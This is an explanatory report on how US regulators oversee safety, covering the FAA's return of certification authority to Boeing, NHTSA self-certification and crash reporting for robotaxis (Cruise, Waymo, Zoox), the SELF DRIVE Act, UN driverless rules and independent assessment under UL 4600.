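The letter also says that the officials cited steadily improving quality, while the FAA's own data showed more problems per inspection. More problems can mean that inspectors are looking harder, so this does not prove quality had fallen, but it gave the officials reason to explain why they thought it had risen. Cantwell found it especially troubling that they made the request in the same month that the Alaska aircraft's fuselage reached Boeing's factory with damaged rivets. The timing is embarrassing, but the FAA still held the authority when it certified that aircraft, and this did not prevent the accident.

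### What the alternating weeks tested

From September 29, 2025, Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAX and 787 aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both groups over eight months, and it returned the authority to Boeing in full.

This is better evidence than most on delegation because it has a comparison group. Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors signed for aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a general change in Boeing's workmanship would have affected both groups' aircraft. If Boeing's staff had been overlooking common defects that the inspectors caught, the comparison should have shown it.

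The strength of the result is hard to judge because the FAA's announcement gave no count of aircraft or defects and did not define "comparable". The Inspector General had urged the agency to set measurable criteria before returning the authority. According to Cantwell, the FAA had agreed to set them by September 30, 2025, the day after the alternating weeks began. Neither the July announcement nor the earlier one that introduced the arrangement (FAA, 2025) mentions any criteria.

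The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month after the door-plug accident and had raised the cap to 47 by summer 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. At those rates Boeing could have built roughly 300 to 375 MAX aircraft in eight months, so each group probably signed for fewer than 200.

A sample of that size is enough to compare common defects. If FAA inspectors found ten minor faults per aircraft on 150 aircraft and Boeing's staff found five per aircraft on the same number, the totals would be 1,500 and 750, and chance could not explain the difference. Serious defects are harder to compare because they are rarer. Suppose the FAA found six and Boeing's staff found three because they missed half of theirs. Even if the two groups were equally careful, Boeing's staff would find three or fewer of nine such defects about a quarter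 of the time. A defect as rare as a missing set of door-plug bolts might not occur in the sample at all, and if it did, both groups might miss it.

Everyone also knew which weeks were Boeing's and which were the FAA's. Boeing's staff had good reason to be careful while the FAA was comparing their results with its own, so those results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in a busy month three years from now. The FAA had a stake in the outcome too, because it wanted its inspectors free for other work. A stronger test would have FAA inspectors re-examine a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had just passed, without telling anyone in advance which ones. That would show directly what Boeing's staff had missed, and the FAA could still do it.

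The comparison also doesn't show whether the design is safe. Even with the original version of MCAS on the MAX, Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors would both have passed every aircraft.

The FAA's best argument for returning the authority is that its inspectors can now watch critical stages of assembly, when a mistake like the missing bolts is still visible. The door-plug accident supports that argument, provided that the inspectors do move to the factory floor. In February 2026 the Inspector General concluded that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee maintenance at United Airlines (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks*, 2026). Although that finding concerned an airline, it is a reason to ask the FAA how many hours its inspectors spend watching assembly at Boeing, and whether that number has risen since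 July.

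## Self-certification of cars and driving software in the United States

In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the job of certifying finished aircraft, giving up a check that American car makers have never faced. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government writes safety standards, the maker certifies that its cars meet them, and NHTSA normally examines a car only once it is on sale. This works well for brakes and seat belts but less well for driving software, because no federal standard yet covers how software drives.

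### What the label certifies

Under section 30115 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a car's maker certifies that the car complies with every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) that applies to it. The certificate is a label, usually on the frame of the driver's door. Nobody may issue it if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know that it is false. Selling a new car without the label is illegal, but the maker does not have to show NHTSA any test results before selling the car.

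By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. For example, in one test under the brake standard, FMVSS 135, a driver brakes from 100 km/h, with a limit on how hard they may press the pedal, and the car must stop within 70 metres. The maker, a government laboratory and a competitor should all measure about the same distance, and none of them has to judge whether the brakes are good enough.

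Courts have enforced the requirement. In 1972, after Chrysler and other carmakers challenged a rule on automatic crash protection, a federal appeals court sent the matter back to the agency because it had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court held that a compliance test must give the same result under the same conditions and must rely on instrument readings instead of opinions.

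The standards set out the tests that NHTSA will run, but the maker doesn't have to run them itself. It can rely on simulations, a supplier's data or experience with a similar model. If the car later fails a government test, the maker must recall it and may face a penalty unless it took reasonable care.

NHTSA's spot tests can't cover every model, so the agency also relies on makers to report their own mistakes. A maker that finds that its cars break a safety standard or have a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA and must then repair the cars without charge. A car can pass every test and still have a defect, such as a steering joint that cracks after three years. NHTSA can investigate suspected defects itself and seek penalties from companies that report late. In 2015 Congress raised the maximum penalty to $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations,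 and both limits rise with inflation.

One advantage of self-certification is that manufacturers can sell new models without waiting for officials to review paperwork. Another is that a manufacturer whose car injures someone can't cite government approval in its defense. The main drawback is that an incorrect certificate can stand for a long time.

In July 2022 Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, announced that it had certified a self-driving car with no steering wheel or pedals as meeting every federal safety standard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's inquiry, calls Zoox an outlier for certifying such a car instead of asking for an exemption. NHTSA demanded an explanation in September 2022 and opened an audit in March 2023. In December 2024, 29 months after the announcement, it reported "multiple apparent noncompliances" after inspecting two of the cars. The process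 took that long even though the fleet had 64 cars and the standards have measurable tests. In August 2025 the agency let Zoox continue demonstrating the cars under an exemption, provided that it removed or covered any claim that they complied.

### What the label leaves out

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are mostly modified Jaguars with ordinary controls. They carry the usual certification label, which covers equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but not how well the software drives.

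The federal standard closest to a driving test is the one for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024. Testers drive the car towards another vehicle or a dummy pedestrian, at any speed within a stated range, and the car must stop without touching it. The standard covers only emergency braking, but an automated driving system also has to merge, obey a police officer's hand signals and wait behind a school bus.

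NHTSA can still treat dangerous driving by software as a defect. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, published a national strategy for automated vehicles in September 2026. Under that strategy, a traffic violation may count as evidence of a defect, according to Fischer (2026) in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. But the legal test for a defect is unreasonable risk, which has no numerical threshold, so NHTSA would have to argue each case after the event.

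States fill part of the gap because they control licensing and traffic law. California requires permits for driverless cars, while some other states require very little. Land Line, a truckers' news service, reports in *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* that more than half the states have laws on automated vehicles, and calls the result a patchwork.

### How NHTSA learns of problems

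Until 2021 NHTSA heard about crashes involving automated vehicles from news reports, the police, or companies that chose to tell it. That year it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes within a set time of learning about them. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises.

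NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, dropping types of crash that had rarely led to follow-up. The new version took effect in June, and from then to the end of the year the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, the agency's dealings with companies over their reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

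The crash totals for Level 2 systems and ADS can't show which technology is safer. Millions of American cars have Level 2 systems and only a few thousand have an ADS, but the order also sets a much lower threshold for reporting an ADS crash. A car maker may never hear about a crash in a customer's car, whereas a robotaxi company owns its cars and can monitor them. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so calculating a crash rate from either total requires other data.

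The seven investigations and seven recalls are better evidence that the order is useful, because they show that NHTSA staff read the reports and act on some of them. They don't show how many problems the agency missed, and a crash-reporting order won't capture dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The reports' value also depends on the honesty of the companies that submit them.

### Cruise's incomplete report

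Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, omitted from a 2023 report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car dragged her as it started to pull over to the kerb. She survived with serious injuries.

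Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. Company staff met officials the next morning and tried to show them the video over a poor internet connection, but did not tell them what it showed. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators more than a plan to deceive.

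California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in November it accepted a $500,000 federal criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

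Without the reporting order, Cruise would have had no federal duty to describe the crash promptly, and omitting the dragging would have been much harder to punish. But $2 million was tiny compared with General Motors' investment, so the fines alone would not have deterred the company much. California had more leverage because it could take away a permit that Cruise needed to operate.

Independent review of the software before the crash might not have prevented it, because an assessor would have needed to ask what the car does after hitting someone who ends up underneath it. A robotaxi company's safety case should answer that question, but nobody outside Cruise had a duty to ask it.

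### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 were an easier test of the system, because the company reported them and nobody was hurt. Waymo describes the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the NHTSA form that makers use to describe a recall. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) gives the number of incidents in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted |
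|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 cars | Waymo |
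| June 16–29 | The cars received new software, and freeway driving resumed from June 25 | Waymo |
| From October 1 | Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes, three of them on November 9 | Waymo had narrowed its freeway operations three days before those three |
| November 11 | California barred Waymo from its freeways | The California DMV; Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for closed lanes and still without a remedy | Waymo |

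Waymo's own monitoring worked fairly well in the spring. None of the events in its report was a crash, so NHTSA would not have learned of them through the crash-reporting order. Waymo noticed them, took its cars off the freeways and decided on a recall eight weeks after the first event. Software also makes recalls much faster. Waymo owned every affected car and updated them all in two weeks, whereas some owners of ordinary cars never bring them in for repair.

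However, nobody outside Waymo had to test the remedy before the cars went back on the freeway. A maker chooses its own remedy and does not need NHTSA's approval. Waymo's report listed 13 entries over 38 days in the spring, and there were 11 over the 40 days to November 9. The fleet was larger by then, so the new software may have reduced the rate. But outsiders can't calculate the rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove, and Waymo restricted freeway driving at various points in both periods.

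Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA has since opened a query, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the fix worked, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. A query is the proper way for NHTSA to check a remedy under the current system, but this one comes about a year late.

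Waymo's other November recall concerned how its cars respond to people directing traffic. A car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars.

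The autumn events ended differently from those in the spring because California imposed a ban. Its DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The DMV cited three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame and another that had tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo stopped freeway driving in other states only after the ban. It might have done so anyway, as it had in May, but it had kept its cars on freeways after narrowing their operations on November 6, and three more entered closed lanes.

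Waymo's injury record suggests that its cars are safer than human drivers, but a system that is safer on average can still repeat a particular mistake. The defect process is meant to deal with that kind of fault, and it dealt with this one slowly and incompletely.

### Where NHTSA judges in advance

NHTSA does review some vehicles before they go into service, mainly because they have no steering wheel. A car without manual controls can't meet standards written for a human driver, so its maker needs an exemption.

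NHTSA grants two main kinds of exemption from its safety standards. Special exemptions cover purposes such as research and demonstration. From 2016 to 2025 the agency issued them for more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems, and in April 2025 it opened the programme to American-built ones. General exemptions allow commercial use. To grant one, NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments, and find that the vehicle qualifies on one of four statutory grounds, such as being at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle.

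On July 31, 2026, NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a two-year general exemption on that ground from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes. Levin, in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*, reports that this was the first such exemption for commercial use of a purpose-built robotaxi. Cruise had applied for an exemption for its own shuttle but never received it. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year but may not sell them to the public.

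The exemption also uses a new method that NHTSA announced in June 2025. In the past the agency attached few conditions to exemptions, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Now it issues an operational authorisation, which sets the current terms for what the ADS can do. A company might start with a few slow streets in good weather, then ask for another authorisation to add faster roads or rain. NHTSA can tighten the terms if the cars perform badly.

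This is the closest NHTSA comes to the FAA's kind of control. Zoox also has to report crashes and cases in which its cars stop inappropriately on the road, publish maps of where it operates, and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*. The duty to report inappropriate stops goes further than the crash order because it would cover a car that blocked a fire engine without hitting anything.

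However, NHTSA judged the vehicle more thoroughly than its driving software. According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said that the Zoox car's systems exceeded what a compliant vehicle would need, but that the agency still wanted to check that the software drove properly. The comparison mostly concerns wipers, mirrors and brakes, while the monitoring conditions cover the driving afterwards.

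Zoox needs staged federal permission because its car has no steering wheel. Waymo operates a much larger fleet without such permission because its cars have steering wheels, although nobody uses them. This is odd, because the presence of a steering wheel is very weak evidence of whether the software can recognise a closed lane.

Even this limited review may not last. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, including those on wipers, brakes, lights and mirrors. Once it finishes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The change makes sense for wipers, since a car with no human driver does not need a clear windscreen. But exemptions also give NHTSA its power to set operating conditions. If the agency removes the need for them before it has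 a standard for driving, a company like Zoox could expand without any federal permission.

### Writing a standard for driving

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADS, which it expects to turn into one or more safety standards. In September it was still preparing an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comments before it proposes a rule. Morrison expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029.

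NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards. The agency announced the project in July 2026, so it would run until about the middle of 2029, after Morrison's deadline. In March, NHTSA (2026) described to Congress its work on simulation, on tests that mix real and virtual objects, and on independent recorders that would measure what happened around a car. It was still researching an objective way to choose which situations to test.

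Choosing which situations to test may be the hardest part of writing a standard. Suppose a standard requires a car travelling at 30 mph to stop for a child-sized dummy that steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. Anyone can repeat the test and see whether the car hits the dummy. But a company that knows the test in advance can train its software on thousands of similar scenes. The car may then pass every time and still fail to stop for a child on a scooter.

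NHTSA could publish a range of situations and pick from it without warning, much as it can choose any speed within the range in its emergency braking standard. This would make it harder to train for the test. It would also make certification harder, because a standard must let the maker make sure that its car complies. A maker can establish that brakes work at 60 km/h by testing them at 50 and 100. It can't rely on the same reasoning for a neural network, which might detect a dummy in a red or blue coat but miss one in grey. By the rule of three, even 300 runs without a failure would leave room for a failure rate of nearly 1%, yet the maker would have to certify that the car passes in every situation in the range.

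Such tests would still be worth having, because a car that fails to stop for a plainly visible child should not be on the road, and a standard would let NHTSA act without first proving an unreasonable risk. But the tests would set only a minimum, and companies might present passing them as proof of much more than that.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar companies from selling an ADS without a safety case. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill on February 5. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system works, the hazard analyses, and the company's criteria for acceptable performance.

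It would also have to explain how the ADS meets a list of competencies, including noticing pedestrians and cyclists, obeying traffic law, responding to emergency crews and school buses, and coming to a safe stop when necessary. Waymo's recalls over school buses and police directions both fall within that list. A safety case would have required Waymo to write down beforehand why it believed its cars would handle these situations correctly, though it would not have guaranteed that they did.

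Nobody outside the company would have to review the case. The company would have to submit it only if NHTSA asked for it, and the bill does not provide for an independent assessor of the kind UL 4600 calls for. The company would set its own acceptance criteria, judge its own evidence against them and certify the result.

Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to this at a House hearing. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as calling the provisions "problematic" because companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely. The best defence of the bill is that reading safety cases only when something looks wrong might be a better use of NHTSA's small staff. The bill would require a safety case for each version of an ADS, so if ten developers each released a new version every month, NHTSA would receive 120 a year under routine submission. Writing the case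 in advance also has some value even if nobody reads it at the time, because investigators could later compare what the company claimed with what it knew.

That defence would be stronger if the law required the parts of a safety case that investigators most need. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a revised text from February 8, says a safety case "may" include some of these, namely the company's safety management system, its procedure for checking software changes, and its monitoring of cars in service. Waymo's repeated incidents suggest that the last two matter a great deal.

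Democrats on the subcommittee mainly objected to the bill's effect on the states. If a company had a safety case, no state could prohibit the sale of its ADS or require it to report crashes. States would keep their power over traffic law and vehicle registration, and people could still sue. Courts would have to decide whether California could still require operating permits. A state stopped Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's freeway driving in 2026, so the loss of that power would be serious unless NHTSA gained something comparable. Supporters answer that companies can't sensibly build cars to meet dozens of different state rules. This is a good argument for a single federal rule, but a weaker one if nobody checks compliance.

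The bill would also replace the crash-reporting order for ADS with a national database. Companies would have at least 30 days to report a serious crash, instead of the current five. Cruise's omission came to light within weeks, and a longer deadline would make such cases harder to catch. But companies would also have to report their mileage every quarter for at least five years, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates.

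The subcommittee approved the bill on February 10 by 12 votes to 11, along party lines (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, 2026). In June, wtfvote.us' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed that vote as the latest action. In May, the full committee approved a broader vehicle-safety bill, which Consumer Reports expects to become part of the transport law that Congress passes every five years. The safety-case duty could still be added to that law. Otherwise, the SELF DRIVE Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

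### One set of UN rules, two ways to sign

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. The draft on which NHTSA had sought comments in January required the manufacturer to have a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company. It also required a valid safety case, suitable testing, and monitoring of the cars once they are on the road.

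The forum adopted the rules in two forms. One is a UN regulation for countries that use type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which has similar technical content but lets each country decide how to enforce it. By voting for the global technical regulation, the United States agreed to consider putting it into domestic law, but it does not have to adopt it.

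Under type approval, a manufacturer applies to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority usually relies on a technical service, often a private testing firm that the manufacturer pays, to carry out or witness the tests and examine the documents. If satisfied with the results, the authority approves the type, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation generally accept the approval. The manufacturer then declares that each car matches the approved type, and the authority checks that production stays consistent. For an automated driving system, the authority also audits the safety management system and assesses the safety case.

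| | Type approval under the UN regulation | US self-certification today | US self-certification under the SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The authority or its technical service assesses it before sale | No federal duty to have one | The maker writes and approves it; NHTSA can ask for it |
| Safety management system | The authority audits it | Voluntary guidance | Optional part of the safety case |
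| How the car drives | Track and road tests before approval | No standard | The maker's own evidence on the listed competencies |
| Meaning of the signature | The authority accepts that the type meets the rules | The car meets the FMVSS, none of which covers an ADS's driving | The maker has also completed a safety case |
| After sale | The maker monitors and reports; the authority can withdraw approval | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | The same, with slower crash reports and added mileage figures |

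Type approval lets an outside authority reject a weak safety case before the cars are sold. It does not guarantee a careful review, however, and European authorities approved the Volkswagen diesels that cheated on emissions tests. Self-certification in the United States avoids the delay and keeps the manufacturer responsible, but a weak safety case would probably be discovered only after an accident.

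The United States can't simply write the UN requirement into an FMVSS, because an FMVSS needs an objective test. Two competent reviewers can read the same safety case and disagree about whether it covers enough kinds of roadworks, and no instrument could show that either is wrong. A rule requiring an adequate safety case would therefore be open to the kind of objection that Chrysler raised in 1972.

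A standard that calls for judgement is riskier for an American manufacturer than for a European one. The European manufacturer learns what the authority thinks before it sells anything, while the American one has to certify its cars before NHTSA has judged them. If NHTSA decided two years later that the safety case had been inadequate, the company would have broken the law with every car it sold in the meantime.

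The SELF DRIVE Act avoids the problem by allowing NHTSA to set "objective content requirements". The agency could check that a safety case has a section on school buses, much as an inspector can check that a car has a seat belt, but it could not use the same rule to reject an unconvincing section. If the cars then drove past stopped school buses, NHTSA would again have to prove a defect.

This difference may also make other countries reluctant to recognise American self-certification, although Fischer reports that the Department of Transportation wants them to. A European authority can accept an American brake certificate fairly easily, because it can buy the car and measure the stopping distance. With an ADS, it would be accepting a safety case that perhaps nobody outside the company had read.

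NHTSA already judges overall safety, which no instrument measures, when it grants exemptions. To let Zoox carry paying passengers, it had to find that the car was at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Congress could require a similar finding on the safety case for any automated driving system before the cars go into service. NHTSA would then need enough engineers who can assess a safety case, or it would have to rely on engineers outside the agency, as the FAA does.

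## Independent assessment under UL 4600

UL 4600 describes how engineers outside the development team can assess a self-driving vehicle's safety case. The standard is voluntary, so an American company can put its cars on the road without following it. Work on it began in 2018, shortly after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The lead technical contributor was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy. A panel of 31 experts voted to approve the text. According to Mobility Engineering, its members came from organisations including Uber, Nissan, an insurance company, the Center for Auto Safety and the Department of Transportation.

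UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020, the second in March 2022 and the third in March 2023. The third was still current in June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It added examples for self-driving trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains. The 2022 edition gave the independent assessor a larger role, so descriptions based on the 2020 edition are out of date on that point.

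### What a safety case has to cover

A safety case under UL 4600 covers the car and whatever else its safety depends on, such as maintenance, roadside equipment and outside services. The standard does not deal with how well a human driver pays attention or takes back control. It requires a security plan but gives little detail on protecting the car from hackers.

Most of the text consists of requirements, each followed by "prompt elements", which are topics or hazards the developer has to consider. Mobility Engineering gives the examples of lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt has one of four grades.

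| Grade | May the developer leave it out? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | No |
| Required | Only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, as a prompt about laser sensors could not apply to a car that has only cameras |
| Highly recommended | Yes, if the developer records a good reason |
| Recommended | Yes, because it is only a suggestion |

Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hardware and software faults, leads engineers to judge hazards one at a time. One of UL 4600's highly recommended prompts is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. Suppose a developer finds 100 ways its car could kill someone and shows that each would cause one death per billion miles. Each risk is less than a tenth of the American average of 11 to 12 deaths per billion miles, but together they would cause 100, more than eight times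 the average. A developer that skipped the sum would have to explain why, and an assessor could ask for the total.

A developer can address every prompt in UL 4600 and still have a weak safety case. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects teams to add hazards that the list of prompts leaves out. A team that treats the list as a form to fill in may write a paragraph under every heading and still overlook the tram lines in the city where its cars will drive. But the list gives an assessor a reason to raise subjects that the developer forgot or would rather not discuss.

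UL 4600 does not say what the argument should look like, so some companies have published templates. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) presents the one from Edge Case Research. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in the conditions it was designed for. This rests on three claims: that the company is well run and takes safety seriously, that its engineers built the car rigorously, and that the company will find and fix problems once the cars are in service.

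Wagner and Carlan accept that a developer can't prove before launch that its car is safer than a human driver, because the car won't have driven enough miles. They would let the developer launch if testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and a plan for monitoring together give good grounds to expect a low risk. Crash records become available only after launch, such as the 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes that, according to UL Standards & Engagement, Waymo reported in 2025. This is reasonable, because nobody could launch a driverless car if proof were required first. But the decision to launch then depends on judgement, so it matters who checks it.

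### How the assessment works

The development team first assesses its own safety case. Under the 2020 edition, the team's experts judged whether the technical arguments were right. The independent assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and whether the reader could trace each claim to its evidence, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The people with the most to gain from a launch therefore made the technical judgement.

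Since 2022 the independent assessor has had to examine the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form, according to Koopman's blog post *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2* (2022). The team still reviews its own work first, which is sensible because its engineers can find many mistakes faster than anyone else.

Under UL 4600, the independent assessor may be an outside organisation or a group within the developer's company that is at arm's length from the project. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register, but the standard does not require it.

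UL 4600 sets conditions for assessors, and Koopman lists several in *Independence and Safety*. Assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest and their basis for claiming competence. They must not have worked on the vehicle's development, and their managers must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. Where a failure could kill someone, an outside body must also accredit the assessor's independence. An external consultant can help a company prepare its safety case or can assess it, but loses its independence by doing both.

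The assessor receives the safety case, but will usually also need to see the test data to judge its technical substance, and perhaps talk to the engineers who collected it. A voluntary standard cannot give the assessor the FAA's legal right to see a company's files, so access depends on the company's cooperation and the terms of the contract.

At the end of the assessment, the assessor writes a report on how far the safety case meets the standard's requirements. The report need not describe the safety case's contents, and the developer need not show either document to the public or to a regulator. The company does not receive a special certificate either. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

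If the assessor thinks the evidence on night driving is too weak, for example, the developer can collect more evidence, limit the cars to daylight, or try to change the assessor's mind. If none of this works, the company should not claim that an independent assessor found its safety case acceptable, but it may still launch. An engineer in a manufacturer's FAA unit has more power to stop a launch, because an aircraft design cannot be approved without the required findings.

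If an assessor refuses to give a favourable assessment, the effect depends on the company's own rules. Koopman asks whether the assessor's opinion is in writing, whether the assessor can veto a release, and whether managers must resolve each problem or may ignore it. A company could promise not to launch without a favourable assessment. Managers with a deadline would then have a reason to help the assessor get answers, because delaying the assessment would also delay the launch.

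### One claim about pedestrians

The draft of UL 4600 that the panel voted on required at least two figures to support a claim about how well a car perceives its surroundings, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxis detect pedestrians reliably enough to stop for them on streets with a 30 mph limit. The two figures would be the false negative rate, which measures how often the system misses a pedestrian, and the false positive rate, which measures how often it reports a pedestrian who isn't there. An assessor needs both because a developer can usually improve one at the expense of the other. A system that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one, but the car would keep braking for nothing and other drivers could run into it.

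The developer tests the system on 10,000 pedestrians, each of whom appears in 50 consecutive camera images, for a total of 500,000 images. The system misses the pedestrian in 10,000 of them, or 2%, which is within the 3% limit the developer set for itself. It also falsely detects pedestrians rarely enough to meet the developer's limit for that error.

An assessor who only audits the paperwork, as under the 2020 edition, would check that the test report exists, contains both rates and refers to the software now in the cars. These checks would catch a missing false positive rate or a report on last year's software. The assessor would also see that 2% is below 3%, then move on to the next claim.

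An assessor who examines the technical substance should ask how the misses are spread across pedestrians. If the system missed each pedestrian in one picture out of 50, it would have found them again a moment later and nobody would have been hurt. If it missed 200 people in all 50 of their pictures and never missed anyone else, the rate would still be 2%, but the car might have run those 200 people over. The assessor should then object that the limit is badly chosen, because it counts missed pictures and the danger depends on whether the same people are missed repeatedly.

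The team's own engineers would probably know the answer already, since they look at the system's failures every day. They may also know things the assessor would have trouble discovering. For example, they might have removed pictures of people half hidden behind parked cars because the labellers couldn't agree on whether anyone was there. The assessor would see only the remaining 500,000 pictures and would have to ask what the team had left out.

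People who have worked on the same system for years can share a blind spot. They may all think of a pedestrian as somebody upright in front of the car. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman, lost track of her and dragged her. Koopman and Widen reject the company's attempt to present this as an unforeseeable freak event, and an outsider who had worked with accident victims might well have foreseen it.

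Even a very good review would tell the public little about this, because the assessor's report could state that the claim about pedestrians meets the standard without giving the 2% and 3% figures or the number of people the system failed to detect.

### How far from the project the reviewer must be

ISO 26262 has four levels of independence for people who review safety work. It generally requires a higher level when a failure would be more dangerous.

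| Level | Who reviews the work | Possible reviewer for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, if the company chooses to have a review | A colleague on the same team |
| I1 | Someone other than the author; the review is compulsory | A colleague on the same team |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team | An engineer who works on the brakes and has a different immediate boss |
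| I3 | Someone outside the author's department, with separate management, resources and authority over release | A member of a separate safety department |
| UL 4600 | Someone who took no part in development, has a separate management chain, and discloses conflicts of interest and qualifications | A member of a separate safety department, or an outside firm |

A reviewer at level I3 and an assessor under UL 4600 can both work for the same chief executive as the author of the work they review. Boeing's certification unit might have met much of what I3 requires while it was reviewing the 737 MAX, but some of its members still reported undue pressure.

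Koopman argues that ISO 26262 also assumes that the company will choose a competent reviewer and that the reporting line is the reviewer's only possible conflict of interest. A review board that understands vehicle operations but knows little about machine learning might find no fault in a confident engineer's account. An assessor whose boss is neutral may still hold stock options worth millions of dollars that will become worthless if the company misses its launch date.

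Koopman's own definition requires an assessor to have technical competence and no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. Many start-up employees would fail this test, whatever their department. A consultant hoping for another contract might also fail, although UL 4600 would treat the consultant as external. UL 4600 handles such conflicts partly through disclosure, which is useful only if the reader is willing to choose a different assessor.

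### Outside reviews of self-driving companies

Uber's self-driving division was an early user of safety cases. It published its framework in July 2019 and let anyone reuse it. Wagner and Carlan report that a team from Edge Case Research independently reviewed the framework before publication.

The review is limited evidence about Uber's cars. A framework outlines the claims a company intends to prove, so a reviewer can judge whether the outline is complete but not whether the cars meet those claims. The review also predated the first edition of UL 4600, so Edge Case could not have checked the framework against the published standard. The account comes from Edge Case itself and gives no details of what the reviewers criticised or what Uber changed.

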